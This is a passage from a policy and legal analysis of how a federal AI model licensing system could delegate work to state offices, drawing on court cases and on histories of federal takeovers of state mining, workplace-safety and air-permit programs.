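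Courts have struggled to apply this rule to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that Congress put in charge of doping control and racetrack safety in 2020. The authority writes rules and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviews them. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck down this arrangement because the FTC could check only whether a rule fit the statute, not whether it was a good rule. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to rewrite the rules, and the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the amended law. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit also accepted the rulemaking provisions, but it struck down the enforcement provisions because the authority could investigate, bring charges and impose fines on its own, with the FTC involved only if somebody appealed. The Sixth Circuit had thought the FTC's power to write rules gave it enough control over enforcement as well.

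In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated all three later rulings and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had just decided. That case involved a fund that telecom companies pay into to subsidize phone and internet service. A private company forecasts how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the forecast to set each quarter's charge. Under the FCC's rules, the figures take effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3, treating the company as an adviser because the FCC could change its figures and made the final decision.

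An AI evaluator could therefore test a model, write a report and recommend a license, provided an official had the time and authority to reject the recommendation. The ruling also gives some support to a deadline after which official silence counts as approval. But judging whether a model is safe takes much more discretion than forecasting phone subsidies, and a court might be less forgiving if an agency approved every report without reading it. Letting the evaluators themselves fine developers or suspend licenses would be even riskier.

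The federal rule limits the delegation of federal power. If a state hands its own licensing power to evaluators, most of the limits come from its constitution and vary by state. But the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process applies everywhere. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Court agreed with a lower court that an Alabama board of independent optometrists had too much money at stake to decide whether to revoke the licenses of optometrists who worked for a rival chain. It still sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider in light of a new state ruling. An evaluator with a large stake in one AI company shouldn't decide whether that company's competitor may release a model.

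### Licensing and speech

If a model counts as speech, requiring a license to release it could be a prior restraint, a government action that stops expression before it happens. Courts treat most prior restraints as unconstitutional.

Developers have a serious argument that licensing language models restricts speech, because people use the models mainly to read and write, and training one involves many choices about what it should express. In the 1990s a federal court in California agreed with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that his encryption code was speech and that he shouldn't need an export license to publish it. A Ninth Circuit panel upheld the ruling in 1999, though it stressed that not all software is expressive. The court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never produced a decision. A license that depended on a model's political answers would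 be especially vulnerable to this argument, because officials would be deciding which opinions the public could read.

The government would answer that it is licensing what a model can do. People don't read a model's billions of numerical weights for their ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. This reasoning applies well to a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network, but less well to a test of whether it explains how to make a pathogen, because there the danger is in the text itself.

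In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment likely protects model algorithms but not weights. They expect courts to permit a licensing system with the right procedures even if models count as speech. They are less confident that courts would let the government classify AI research. They regard this as a classic prior restraint, which would require the government to prove direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Congress would be wise to license models but not restrict scientific papers.

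The procedures come mostly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a theater owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court said that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the law doesn't protect it, and the courts must rule promptly. If all of this applied to AI, the regulator would have to prove that a model was dangerous, and a license would lose much of its advantage over an emergency order. But in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licensing adult businesses, three justices would have dropped the duty to go to court, partly because a business with a lot at stake will sue for itself, as a frontier developer would. A cautious legislature would still set a firm deadline for each decision and require the tests to be published, so that officials couldn't reject a model because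 they disliked its answers.

Safety reports also raise a First Amendment issue, because the amendment limits what the government can make a company say. The Knight Institute's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a Ninth Circuit case over California's law on disclosing training data, argues that the public needs more transparency about AI systems. Confidential reports to a licensing office should be easier to defend than compulsory public statements.

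Congress would have to pass a statute in any case. Mark and Scher argue that an agency could not build a licensing system on existing law because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize rules of great economic and political importance. They also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI.

### The hearing before a suspension

A license holder has a property interest in the license, so the government can't take it away without due process. An applicant's rights depend on the statute. If the statute provides that a developer "shall" receive a license when its model passes certain tests, passing them creates a claim that a court will protect. If the statute leaves the decision to an official's judgment, the claim is much weaker. Mark and Scher consider the due process risks negligible but advise lawmakers to specify what a developer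 is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing the license holder's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra procedure against the government's interest. Revoking a license over a paperwork failure would normally require notice and a hearing first. In an emergency, the government can act and hold the hearing afterward.

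In *Hodel*, the Court upheld a law that required federal inspectors to halt mining at once if it put the public in immediate danger, without hearing from the company first. The company could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing near the mine. The Court found these procedures sufficient because protecting public safety justifies quick action and the hearing followed soon after. An emergency power over AI models could follow the same pattern if the law defined the dangers that justify a halt and set short deadlines for review.

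The hearing must still come soon after the suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court accepted that they could suspend him on the strength of the test, but required a prompt hearing afterward. State law set no prompt date for a hearing and allowed 30 days after it for a decision, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Anthropic shutdown in June lasted 18 days, and under a timetable like New York's it would have ended before the company got a decision.

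## Federal takeovers: case histories

Even if a takeover clause is constitutional, a federal agency has to decide to use it. Agencies have used such clauses in coal mining, workplace safety and air pollution. Four of those takeovers lasted more than three years, so a federal AI agency that took over a state's licensing program might have to license several generations of models before returning the program to the state.

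### Coal mining: one state rebuilt and another quit

The 1977 strip-mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Hodel* puts the Interior Department's Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) in charge of approving state programs. Approved states receive federal grants toward their costs and money to clean up abandoned mines. OSMRE's *Petition to Initiate Rulemaking on Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1987) describes how the office oversees these programs. OSMRE evaluates each one at least once a year. If it suspects a violation at a mine, it notifies the state. If the state neither acts within ten days nor gives a good reason for waiting, OSMRE must inspect the mine itself. When a whole program fails, OSMRE can enforce the state's rules itself or, in extreme cases, withdraw its approval.

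Oklahoma mine operators blocked the state's program with restraining orders, then persuaded the legislature to rescind its regulations in early 1981. The state adopted new ones under threat of a federal takeover, and OSMRE approved them on April 2, 1982. *The First Decade of the Implementation of the Surface Mining Control* (Vestal, 1988) describes a state mining department that had long treated operators as a constituency to protect and that lacked trained staff. In its first annual review, OSMRE criticized the department's inspections, permits and handling of the bonds that companies post to guarantee cleanup.

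OSMRE's director wrote to Oklahoma's governor, and OSMRE and the state agency exchanged documents for eight months. On November 17, 1983, OSMRE declared publicly that the state was not running its program adequately. At the hearings that followed, landowners, environmentalists and some coal companies asked for a takeover. These companies complained of favoritism and said that state and federal inspectors often disagreed. On April 30, 1984, more than a year after the director's letter, OSMRE took over inspection and enforcement, while Oklahoma continued to issue permits.

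OSMRE sent seven inspectors to a state with 23 coal producers and soon expanded its staff there to 17. The agency issued 640 notices of violation and 235 orders to stop work. Operators who were used to verbal warnings wanted the state back in charge, so they formed a lobbying group and pressed the legislature to fund the department properly. Its budget rose from $1.5 million to $2.1 million and its staff from 33 to 57, even though state revenues were falling. The Clean Air Act's offset sanction also relies on industry pressing the state to fix its program.

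The federal inspections partly replaced the state's own. A May 1984 law, found in the Oklahoma Statutes' *Federally inspected reclamation activities* (2019), let the department inspect mines less often during a federal takeover. A federal AI agency should likewise expect a state to do less once the federal government is paying for the work.

Oklahoma asked for its powers back within seven months but did not regain full authority until three years later, on October 2, 1987. OSMRE demanded revisions to the state's plan and then approved a phased return that began on January 1, 1986. OSMRE and the state agency had to inspect each site together before OSMRE handed it over. The 1977 act contained no test for when a state had improved enough, so OSMRE used its own discretion. Vestal argues that clear rules would have made the process more predictable.

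Tennessee received the same sanction in the same month but responded by repealing most of its mining law. According to OSMRE's *Tennessee Abandoned Mine Land Program* (2013), the agency notified the governor of the program's failures on April 8, 1983 and took over inspection and enforcement on April 18, 1984. The repeal came four weeks later and took effect on October 1. OSMRE withdrew its approval of the state's program on that date and has regulated Tennessee's coal mines ever since. In mid-2026, the eCFR's *Part 942* still contained federal rules for the state dating from October 1984.

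Tennessee also lost its annual federal grants for cleaning up abandoned mines. It didn't rebuild its program to get them back, and in 2006 Congress made it eligible again without a state program. Tennessee's legislators apparently found federal regulation tolerable, as did Idaho's governor, who gave up nuclear licensing seven years after Tennessee's repeal. The repeal gave OSMRE four and a half months to prepare a complete federal program.

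Vestal suspects that OSMRE chose these two states partly because their programs were easy to take over. They ranked 17th and 19th among 26 coal states, their coal industries had little political influence, and a small federal team could handle the work. Kentucky had more than 7,000 mining operations, and by one estimate taking over its program would have required 300 to 400 more federal staff. Takeover was therefore least likely in the states where a weak program could do the most damage.

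Staffing would be less of an obstacle for frontier AI because there are few developers. A takeover of California's program might require dozens of specialists, though they would be expensive and hard to hire. The developers' political influence would be a bigger problem, since they include some of the country's most valuable companies.

In 1985 ten citizens' groups asked OSMRE to bind itself to deadlines. A failing state would get at most 90 days to correct a problem. If it didn't, a hearing and loss of approval would follow. That schedule would probably have forced a decision on Oklahoma in 1983, had it existed then. OSMRE refused the request in April 1987, arguing that its existing rules were detailed enough.

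How closely OSMRE watches the states also depends on who is president. In February 2026 it finished rewriting its oversight rules for the third time in six years, according to National Law Review's *OSM Finalizes Oversight Rules to Closely Resemble 2020 Version* (2026). The new version requires OSMRE to give a state notice and a chance to correct an alleged violation, and it undoes a 2024 rule that let citizens take complaints straight to OSMRE. Three environmental groups sued in April, according to National Law Review's *Coal Mine Federal Oversight Rules Challenged in Litigation (Again)* (2026). A state that expects a more lenient administration after the next election has another reason to delay fixing problems.

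### Oklahoma again: a takeover without a failure

Oklahoma lost its coal program a second time, for a reason unrelated to its performance. In July 2020 the Supreme Court held in *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, a criminal case, that Congress had never disestablished the Muscogee (Creek) Reservation in eastern Oklahoma. The mining act excludes reservations from state programs. On April 2, 2021, OSMRE told Oklahoma that it could no longer regulate mines on the reservation and asked the state to hand over that work within 30 days.

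The state's attorney general called this an "ill-advised power grab" and advised state agencies not to comply (Oklahoma Attorney General's *Your demand appears to have no adequate basis in law*). OSMRE went ahead, and in June it extended the decision to the Cherokee and Choctaw reservations. It also refused two state funding requests until Oklahoma rewrote them to reflect the change. All of Oklahoma's surface coal mining appeared to lie within the three reservations, so the state no longer had any to regulate. Oklahoma sued, failed to win an injunction in December 2021 and shut its program down. Judge Friot ruled for OSMRE in November 2022 (*State of Oklahoma v. United States Department of the Interior*).

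Friot confined his ruling to mining, where the statute was explicit. In October 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an EPA decision that lets Oklahoma run more than two dozen environmental programs on tribal lands, according to Tulsa Today's *Clarifying Narrow Nature of McGirt* (2026).

OSMRE conceded in the case that the mining act has no procedure for a state that loses authority because of a change in the law. An AI statute could easily have the same gap. If a court decided that a developer belonged under a different state's office, or the developer moved, somebody would have to transfer its license, its test results and any open investigation. Congress should write rules for these transfers separately from the rules for failing states, because there is no fault to prove and no reason for a long warning period.

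### Workplace safety: North Carolina and Arizona

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets states enforce workplace-safety rules under plans approved by the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). After initial approval, both governments can enforce. OSHA can agree to suspend its enforcement while keeping the right to resume it. It gives up that right only when it grants "final approval," which requires the state to perform at least as effectively as OSHA and employ enough inspectors, as OSHA (1996) explained when North Carolina applied.

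North Carolina had run its own program since the 1970s without final approval. On September 3, 1991, a fire at the Imperial Food Products chicken plant in Hamlet killed 25 workers, some of them behind doors that the company kept locked to prevent theft. The state had never inspected the 11-year-old plant. Later that month, the AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, asked OSHA to withdraw its approval of the state's whole program (OSHA, 1991).

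On October 24, 51 days after the fire, OSHA took the milder step of resuming enforcement alongside the state. Federal inspectors took over new safety complaints and all investigations of deaths, according to JLC's *Eight-Penny News* (1992). OSHA had never done this to a state in its 21-year history, though it added only four investigators (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Taking Over Enforcement of N. Carolina Worker Safety Laws*). Under threat of a wider takeover, North Carolina doubled its number of inspectors.

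OSHA suspended its own enforcement again on March 7, 1995, and granted the state final approval on December 10, 1996. North Carolina then had more independence than before the fire, because OSHA had given up the power that let it return within weeks. By 2011 the state's inspections had fallen to about 4,500, the lowest level in a decade, though a workplace-safety advocate told reporters that the program was still stronger than in 1991 (Claims Journal, 2011).

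A federal agency that keeps its own right to enforce can investigate a dangerous model without first proving that a whole state program has failed, which makes this power attractive for AI. But OSHA had the same power throughout the 11 years in which nobody inspected the Hamlet plant, and used it only after 25 people died there.

Arizona's case shows how much harder it is for a federal agency to resume enforcement after giving a state plan final approval. OSHA approved Arizona's plan in 1985 and proposed to revoke that final approval on April 21, 2022, which would have restored its right to enforce alongside the state. The agency complained of failures going back nearly a decade, according to Insurance Journal's *Department of Labor Withdrawing Proposal to Revoke Approval of Arizona’s OSHA Plan* (2023). Arizona had not adopted high enough maximum penalties, several safety standards or the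 emergency COVID-19 rule for health-care workers.

In response to the proposal, Arizona adopted missing rules, including updated construction standards (National Law Review's *Arizona Gets to Keep Its State-Operated Workplace Safety and Health Program* (2023)), and OSHA postponed its hearing and reopened the comment period. OSHA withdrew the proposal on February 15, 2023, ten months after making it. The U.S. Department of Labor (2023) acknowledged reports that Arizona was carrying out fewer inspections, but said the original notice did not cover that issue.

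Arizona quickly fixed its rules under the threat of a federal takeover, but whether it was inspecting enough workplaces remained unresolved. An AI agency could make the same mistake and leave enforcement unresolved if its deficiency notice listed only the tests missing from a state's regulations. The notice should also cover the state's staffing and the reviews it has completed, and the agency should be able to add new findings without restarting the process.

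### Air permits: Texas and a new kind of pollutant

Texas is the most relevant case for AI because it was a capable state that refused to regulate something new. Under a rule the EPA issued in June 2010, some large industrial projects would need construction permits covering greenhouse gases from January 2, 2011. Companies need these permits before they build, and they are separate from Title V operating permits. Texas challenged the EPA's rules in court and refused to extend its permit program to greenhouse gases, so companies there would soon need permits that no agency could issue.

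The EPA solved the problem by concluding that it had been wrong to fully approve Texas's program 18 years earlier, because the state had not shown that it had the legal authority to cover newly regulated pollutants, according to the law firm Liskow. On December 30, 2010, three days before the requirement began, the agency reduced its approval to a partial one and created a federal permit program for greenhouse gases in Texas. It skipped the usual public comment period but limited the rule to four months. The EPA (2010) said the rule would let companies go ahead with plans to build or expand.

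A federal appeals court briefly paused the rule, then lifted the pause on January 12, 2011. The EPA adopted a lasting version in May, after public comment. Texas kept the rest of its program, so one project could need a state permit for its other pollutants and a federal permit for greenhouse gases. Seven other states that had missed a deadline to update their programs received a similar federal plan (EPA's *Action To Ensure Authority To Issue Permits* (2010)). In February 2014 the EPA (2014) proposed returning greenhouse gas permitting to Texas, and it later did so with three limited exceptions.

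Something similar could easily happen with AI. Suppose a state's licensing law covers chatbots but was written before developers could run thousands of agents together for days, and the legislature won't update it. Under the Title V rules, a state normally has a year to revise its program, and by then a developer may have released several new models. A federal agency that took the EPA's approach could license the new systems from the first day and leave the state in charge of the rest. Developers might well welcome this, since otherwise they couldn't lawfully release the new systems.

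To act this fast, the EPA had to search an 18-year-old decision for an error. Congress could avoid that by limiting a state's approval to the classes of model the state has agreed to license and leaving all others to the federal agency by default.

However, in June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* that a plant could not need one of these permits because of its greenhouse gases alone, but that the EPA could still require limits on greenhouse gases at plants that needed a permit for other pollutants. Texas was therefore partly right about the law, and the federal requirement had gone further than the act allowed for more than three years. An AI agency that fills gaps quickly will sometimes enforce a bad rule quickly, so developers need a way to challenge the rule while the federal program is running.

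### Partial, concurrent and full takeover

| Case | Time before federal action | What the federal agency did | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma coal, 1984 | Over a year from the first letter | Took over inspection and enforcement | 3 years 5 months | State rebuilt its program |
| Tennessee coal, 1984 | A year from the notice | Took over inspection and enforcement, then everything | Since 1984 | State repealed its law |
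| Oklahoma coal, 2021 | 9 months from *McGirt*, then 30 days' notice | Took over all mines on three reservations | Still in effect in November 2022 | Court upheld the transfer |
| North Carolina safety, 1991 | 51 days from the fire | Enforced alongside the state | 3 years 4 months | Final approval in 1996 |
| Arizona safety, 2022 | None taken | Proposed to regain the right to enforce | Proposal lasted 10 months | State adopted missing rules |
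| Texas air, 2010 | 3 days before permits were needed | Issued greenhouse gas permits | More than 3 years | EPA returned most of the work |

In a partial takeover, the state office survives and can improve, as Oklahoma's did. But dividing the work by function, with the state issuing permits and federal staff enforcing them, would suit AI poorly. The engineers who study a model before its release are best placed to notice when it later violates its license. Texas's division by type of pollutant would suit AI better, because one office could handle a given class of model from application to enforcement.

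Concurrent enforcement was the fastest response to a failure and apparently among the cheapest. It is also easy to reverse, because the state keeps enforcing throughout. It suits inspections and incident investigations, where a second team can only add scrutiny, but not licensing decisions, where the two offices might give a developer opposite answers.

A full federal takeover makes it clear who is responsible, but Tennessee's takeover has lasted 42 years. Once a state has repealed its law and lost its staff, it has to spend money to rebuild its program, while leaving regulation to the federal government saves it money. A federal AI agency would do best to keep a permanent right to investigate in every state, take over licensing for individual classes of model when a state won't license them, and reserve full takeover for states that quit or refuse to improve.

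All of these cases were dramatic enough to leave a public record. If a state quietly hires three more inspectors after a federal official calls the governor's staff, probably nobody writes a history of it. The threat of a takeover got Oklahoma to adopt its 1982 mining rules, but that success might have been forgotten if the program hadn't failed so badly afterward. After the Hamlet fire, OSHA conducted special evaluations of every other state program (OSHA, 1995), and some states may have fixed problems to avoid what happened to North Carolina.

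The missing cases could show that the threat of takeover works more or less often than the known cases suggest. For example, federal officials might privately warn 20 states, of which 16 fix their programs, two ignore the warning without consequence and two are taken over. The threat would have worked 80 percent of the time, but historians would probably write about only the two takeovers. They would write the same two histories if 16 states had ignored the warning and only two had fixed their programs.

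## Program records and statistical studies

The Clean Air Act's program records cover every state, including those where nothing notable happened, so they show how often states missed deadlines and how often they faced consequences for it. Economists have used similar records to compare state and federal enforcement.

### Permits that came ten years late

Under Title V's original schedule, states should have issued all their first permits by November 1997. By early 1998, they had issued about 2,100 of an estimated 11,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Permitting* (2016). By the end of 2001, they had issued 13,036 of 18,709, or 70 percent, and only 21 of the 112 state and local agencies had finished, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA and State Progress In Issuing Title V Permits* (2002). The share issued did not reach 99 percent until January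 2008.

The inspector general examined six states and found that three lacked money or staff. Massachusetts, for example, collected $1.3 million in permit fees in 2000 and spent $1.9 million. Permit writers in all six states struggled with the EPA's complicated rules on toxic air pollutants. Their offices also had to issue construction permits by fixed deadlines, and two offices kept their Title V staff off that work.

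The delays did little harm to plant owners, because a plant that had applied could keep running. EPA officials told the inspector general that companies therefore had no reason to press for their permits, though the evaluation of the six states found no company that had used the rule to stall. The same rule would do more damage in AI, where a developer could release a model, profit from it and retire it before the state decided on the application.

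Most agencies should have finished issuing permits by December 2000, but 89 agencies had not finished a year later. As of February 2002, the EPA had not sent any of them a deficiency notice for lateness. Its first notices under Title V, in December 2001, concerned flaws in state regulations.

EPA officials told the inspector general they were reluctant partly because they worried that notices would harm their partnership with the states. The agency's lawyers also believed that it needed a regulation setting the order of sanctions before it could impose any under Title V, and it had not issued one more than 11 years after the law passed. A takeover would also be expensive. The EPA could charge plants fees, but the money would go to the Treasury, and the agency couldn't spend it until Congress released it. The state could keep charging its own fees. An AI statute could remove much of this reluctance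 by letting the federal agency spend the fees it collects during a takeover.

In 2001 the EPA instead obtained letters from 39 agencies promising to finish issuing permits by December 2003 and acknowledging that they could receive a deficiency notice if they fell behind. It had no national plan for agencies that broke the promise, or for the other 50 that still had permits to issue.

### Two years that became seven

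Ninety-nine programs began with interim approval, according to EPA's *Revision to Interim Approval Requirements* (2001). The statute limited that approval to two years, but many states objected that they would have to revise their programs twice, first to fix the listed defects and again when the EPA finished rewriting its own rules. In October 1996 the EPA gave itself the power to extend the approvals, which it did four times. The last extension, granted in May 2000, extended interim approval for 86 programs until December 1, 2001. A year later, only 15 of the original 99 had corrected their defects. By early 2005 the EPA had apparently abandoned its rewrite without issuing the rules the states had been waiting for.

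The Sierra Club and the New York Public Interest Research Group sued over the last extension. Their lawyer argued that the act explicitly prohibited such delays, according to Earthjustice's *SUIT SEEKS STRONGER AIR POLLUTION PROGRAMS FOR MOST OF THE COUNTRY*. The EPA filed a proposed settlement in November 2000, under which it gave up its power to grant extensions and invited public complaints about state programs. A court later ordered the agency to pay litigation costs, according to the Department of Justice. The act's provision for these costs lets a nonprofit with little money enforce a deadline that the agency does not want to meet.

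With no more extensions available, states moved quickly. Hawaii, which had held interim approval since December 1994, submitted its corrections on September 21, 2001, and the EPA fully approved its program on November 30, a day before the deadline. The EPA also approved all 34 of California's local programs. Connecticut and Maryland missed the deadline, and the EPA's *Air pollution control* notice put a federal permit program into effect in both states on December 1. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless writes that the EPA started a few takeovers but never imposed one. The accounts may differ over whether a federal program that has not yet issued any permits counts as a takeover.

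The same agencies, with the same defects, did little during five years of movable deadlines, and most of them acted once a court settlement fixed the date. This is the best evidence in the air records that a believable threat works. But the EPA decided which repairs were good enough, and it would have had to run dozens of programs itself if it had rejected them, so some of its approvals may have been generous.

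Federal officials have approved state water permit programs that fall short of federal requirements. Wu surveyed the criminal codes of all 47 states with approved programs under the Clean Water Act and found that 34 didn't authorize appropriate felony penalties for all knowing violations, although federal law requires state standards to be at least as strict as its own. An AI agency would face similar pressure to approve weak programs as a takeover date approached. An outside auditor could check a sample of its approvals.

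### Fees, audits and the latest findings

The EPA has had trouble enforcing the rule that permit fees pay only for the permit program. Its regional offices reviewed the fees of 28 of the 112 agencies between 1998 and 2001. In its response to the 2002 audit, the EPA reported that Maryland and Idaho had spent permit fees on other things.

Twelve years later, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced EPA Oversight Needed to Address Risks From Declining Clean Air Act* (2014) warned that weak oversight of fees was still putting state programs at risk. The office's *EPA's Title V Program Needs to Address Ongoing Fee Issues* (2022) found that the problem persisted. Nine of the EPA's ten regions reported falling fee revenue, and some said legislatures had taken surplus fees for purposes such as closing a budget deficit. Meanwhile, the number of plants that needed permits had grown by 24 percent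 in five years, to 12,726.

Each region was supposed to evaluate one program a year and generally did. At that rate, evaluating all 112 programs would take about 11 years. Some evaluators examined financial data, while others relied on a few questions about fees. A federal AI agency overseeing three state programs could evaluate each one every year, so the slow pace of the air program evaluations is probably too pessimistic a guide for AI.

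The fee system would be more fragile, though. In a survey by NACAA (2015), an association of air agencies, 50 agencies spent a combined $186 million on programs covering 6,880 plants, or about $27,000 per plant, so losing one plant hardly affects an agency's budget. If a state AI office cost $20 million a year and licensed four developers, each would owe $5 million. The developers could easily afford it, but the office would lose a quarter of its income if one moved away.

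More recent audits have found gaps in inspection. *EPA, watchdog clash over state air permitting oversight* (Reilly, 2024) reported that in July 2024 the inspector general faulted Texas, California and the EPA because the two states were failing to track potentially significant polluters. An April 2026 audit covered hazardous waste, which states also regulate with federal authorization. Between 2020 and 2024, the EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large waste generators and found violations at 4,661, or 85 percent of those inspected (Borst, 2026, *Watchdog*). If the other 1,328 sites had violations at the same rate, inspectors missed violations at about 1,100 of them.

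The EPA may also be losing its capacity to step in. Bogardus (2026) reports in *Reorg may hinder EPA's mission, watchdog says* that thousands of employees have left and that the inspector general warned in May that reorganization could endanger the agency's mission.

### How often states lose anything

The longest record of sanctions comes from state plans for cleaning up polluted areas, and Title V borrows its penalties from that program. *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations* (McCarthy, 1997) reports that the EPA started the countdown to sanctions 855 times between 1990 and October 1997. Fourteen of those countdowns ended in the offset sanction. In two of the fourteen cases, which involved small parts of Montana and Missouri, the state also faced the freeze on highway money.

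Even those figures overstate how often the EPA chose to punish a state. Six of the 14 sanctions took effect during a government shutdown, and the agency lifted them when it reopened. States also generally recovered withheld highway money, because they had four years to claim it. But any 18-month period that began after April 1996 was still running when McCarthy counted the sanctions, so the final number was probably higher than 14.

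EPA's *Status of Active Sanction Clocks under the Clean Air Act* (2026) lists 30 open deadlines as of May 22. It omits deadlines the agency has formally closed, so the two counts below measure different things.

| | McCarthy, 1990 to October 1997 | EPA, open on May 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 855 started | 30 open |
| Offset sanction | 14 imposed | 7 in force |
| Highway sanction | 2 imposed | Date passed in 4 of the 7 |
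| Stayed or deferred | No count | 20 |
| Still running | No count | 3 |

In practice, EPA officials can stop these penalties, although the Federal Highway Administration's *Clean Air Act Sanctions* (2015) describes them as automatic. In six of the 20 deferrals, the area's air had met the standard. In the other 14, the EPA had provisionally accepted a repair, often shortly before the sanctions were due. The EPA published Denver's deferral on June 18, 2025, before an offset sanction due on July 8. It published deferrals for five California air districts on May 3, 2024, two days after the sanctions were due.

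The same table shows part of the federal review backlog. Of the 14 provisional repairs, 12 had waited more than a year for the EPA to close the matter, and eight had waited more than two. One case in the Sacramento area dates from May 2011. Clint Woods, a former EPA air official who now runs Indiana's environmental agency, wants state plans and permits to count as approved if the EPA takes too long, according to Inside EPA's *Clean Air Report*. That would clear the backlog, but some approvals would take effect without being checked, as with euro-area bank licenses.

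Sanctions that do take effect don't always get the problem fixed. Hayden, Arizona, has been under the offset sanction since June 2022, partly over a rule for the town's smelter. If few other companies want to build there, few will complain to the governor. In Guam, where the offset sanction also began in June 2022, six parts of the plan were missing. In November 2025, the EPA lifted the penalties for two parts it had approved and suspended them for the other four because the air met the standard.

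A case involving 13 state and local agencies shows how slowly a sanction can begin and end. The agencies were supposed to revise their rules on emissions during equipment startups and breakdowns by November 2016. The EPA didn't find that 12 of them had missed the deadline until January 2022, and it added West Virginia in 2023. South Dakota came under the offset sanction in August 2023. In March 2024 a federal court struck down much of the EPA's original demand, including the part that applied to South Dakota. The sanction stayed in place for another 27 months, until the EPA withdrew its finding against the state in June 2026 in *Partial Withdrawals of Findings of Failure to Submit State Implementation Plan (SIP)* (2026). An AI statute should end a sanction as soon as a court strikes down the rule behind it.

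Penalties are more common when no official has to accuse a state of failing. Federal law requires local transportation plans to fit the state's air quality plan, and an area that can't show that its plans fit enters a "lapse," which blocks many federally funded road projects. Between 1997 and 2003, 63 areas had lapses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Conformity Under the Clean Air Act*. Congress then gave newly designated polluted areas a 12-month grace period before a lapse. In the years after 2007 that the report covers, only seven areas lapsed, and all but one of the lapses ended within a year.

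For AI, a comparable trigger might be a missed filing. If a state failed to upload its review of a licensed model within 30 days, part of its grant could stop until it did, without a federal official having to declare the state a failure.

### Comparing state and federal enforcement

Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, tested whether states neglect pollution that flows to their neighbors. Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA can authorize a state to run its own permit program. She used water-quality readings from rivers around the country and controlled for each monitoring location, so that a naturally dirty river would not be mistaken for lax regulation. Water quality downstream of authorized states was about 4 percent worse, at a cost of $17 million a year.

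States choose when to seek authorization, so part of the difference could be due to something else that changed at the same time, such as local industry. The effect is also small. But a river carries only some of a state's pollution across the border, whereas nearly all the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall outside the state that licensed it, so that state would be much more tempted to neglect the safety of people elsewhere.

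Grooms (2015), in *Enforcing the Clean Water Act*, examined what happened within states when they took over from the EPA. She used an event study, which compares outcomes before and after a change that reaches different places at different times. The share of facilities in violation barely changed overall, but in states with a long record of corruption it fell sharply compared with other states. In her dissertation, *Three Essays On Enforcement and Compliance with Water Regulation*, Grooms also tested political ideology, income, the size of government and other traits, and none seemed to account for the difference.

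It seems more likely that officials in corrupt states stopped recording violations than that facilities there suddenly became cleaner. The data can't settle this, because the regulators being studied help produce the records. A federal AI agency would have the same problem if it judged a state by the number of violations the state reported, so it would need to repeat some of the state's tests itself.

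Her finding that states on average do about as well as the federal government may also be less useful for AI than the exception to it. If two states license most frontier developers, the average across all states matters little.

Workplace safety allows another comparison because OSHA inspects private workplaces in some states and state officials inspect them in others. Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* used data from the construction industry and found that state inspectors used traditional enforcement tools more sparingly than federal inspectors did. Morantz's earlier study, *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization*, found that repeat inspections of the same site or firm significantly reduced later violations only under federal enforcement.

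These comparisons are inconclusive, partly because states chose whether to run their own programs, so the two groups may have differed from the start. An inspector who persuades a builder to fix a scaffold without issuing a citation will also look weak in the data, even if the workers are just as safe. The result on repeat inspections is harder to dismiss because it concerns what firms did after the inspectors left.

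### Why a low sanction rate proves little

Sanctions might be rare because states fear them and fix their programs, or because states know that the EPA will find an excuse not to impose them. The sanction rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | States fear the sanction | States expect an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| States that fail federal review | 100 | 100 |
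| Repaired by the deadline | 98 | 40 |
| Missed the deadline and excused | 0 | 58 |
| Missed the deadline and sanctioned | 2 | 2 |
| Sanctioned share of those that missed it | 100% | About 3% |

Both columns have a sanction rate of 2 percent, close to the 1.6 percent in McCarthy's count. McCarthy believed the threat of sanctions was often enough, because states generally submitted acceptable plans within 18 months. The 2026 table mostly supports him. The date for the offset sanction had passed in 27 of the 30 open cases. The EPA had either a proposed repair or evidence of clean air in all 20 cases it deferred, so it never simply granted more time.

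The late permits under Title V support the other explanation. The EPA sent no deficiency notices to 89 agencies that were late in issuing permits, whereas the state in the earlier theoretical example had to expect a more than one-in-three chance of a sanction before it would comply.

The difference seems to be whether the EPA has started the deadline. States have good reason to fear a deadline that is already running, but they can reasonably doubt that the EPA will start one. McCarthy's 855 deadlines all began after an official had made a formal finding, but the late permits never reached that stage. The practical lesson for AI is to make more deadlines start automatically, since longer penalties won't help if officials never begin the process.

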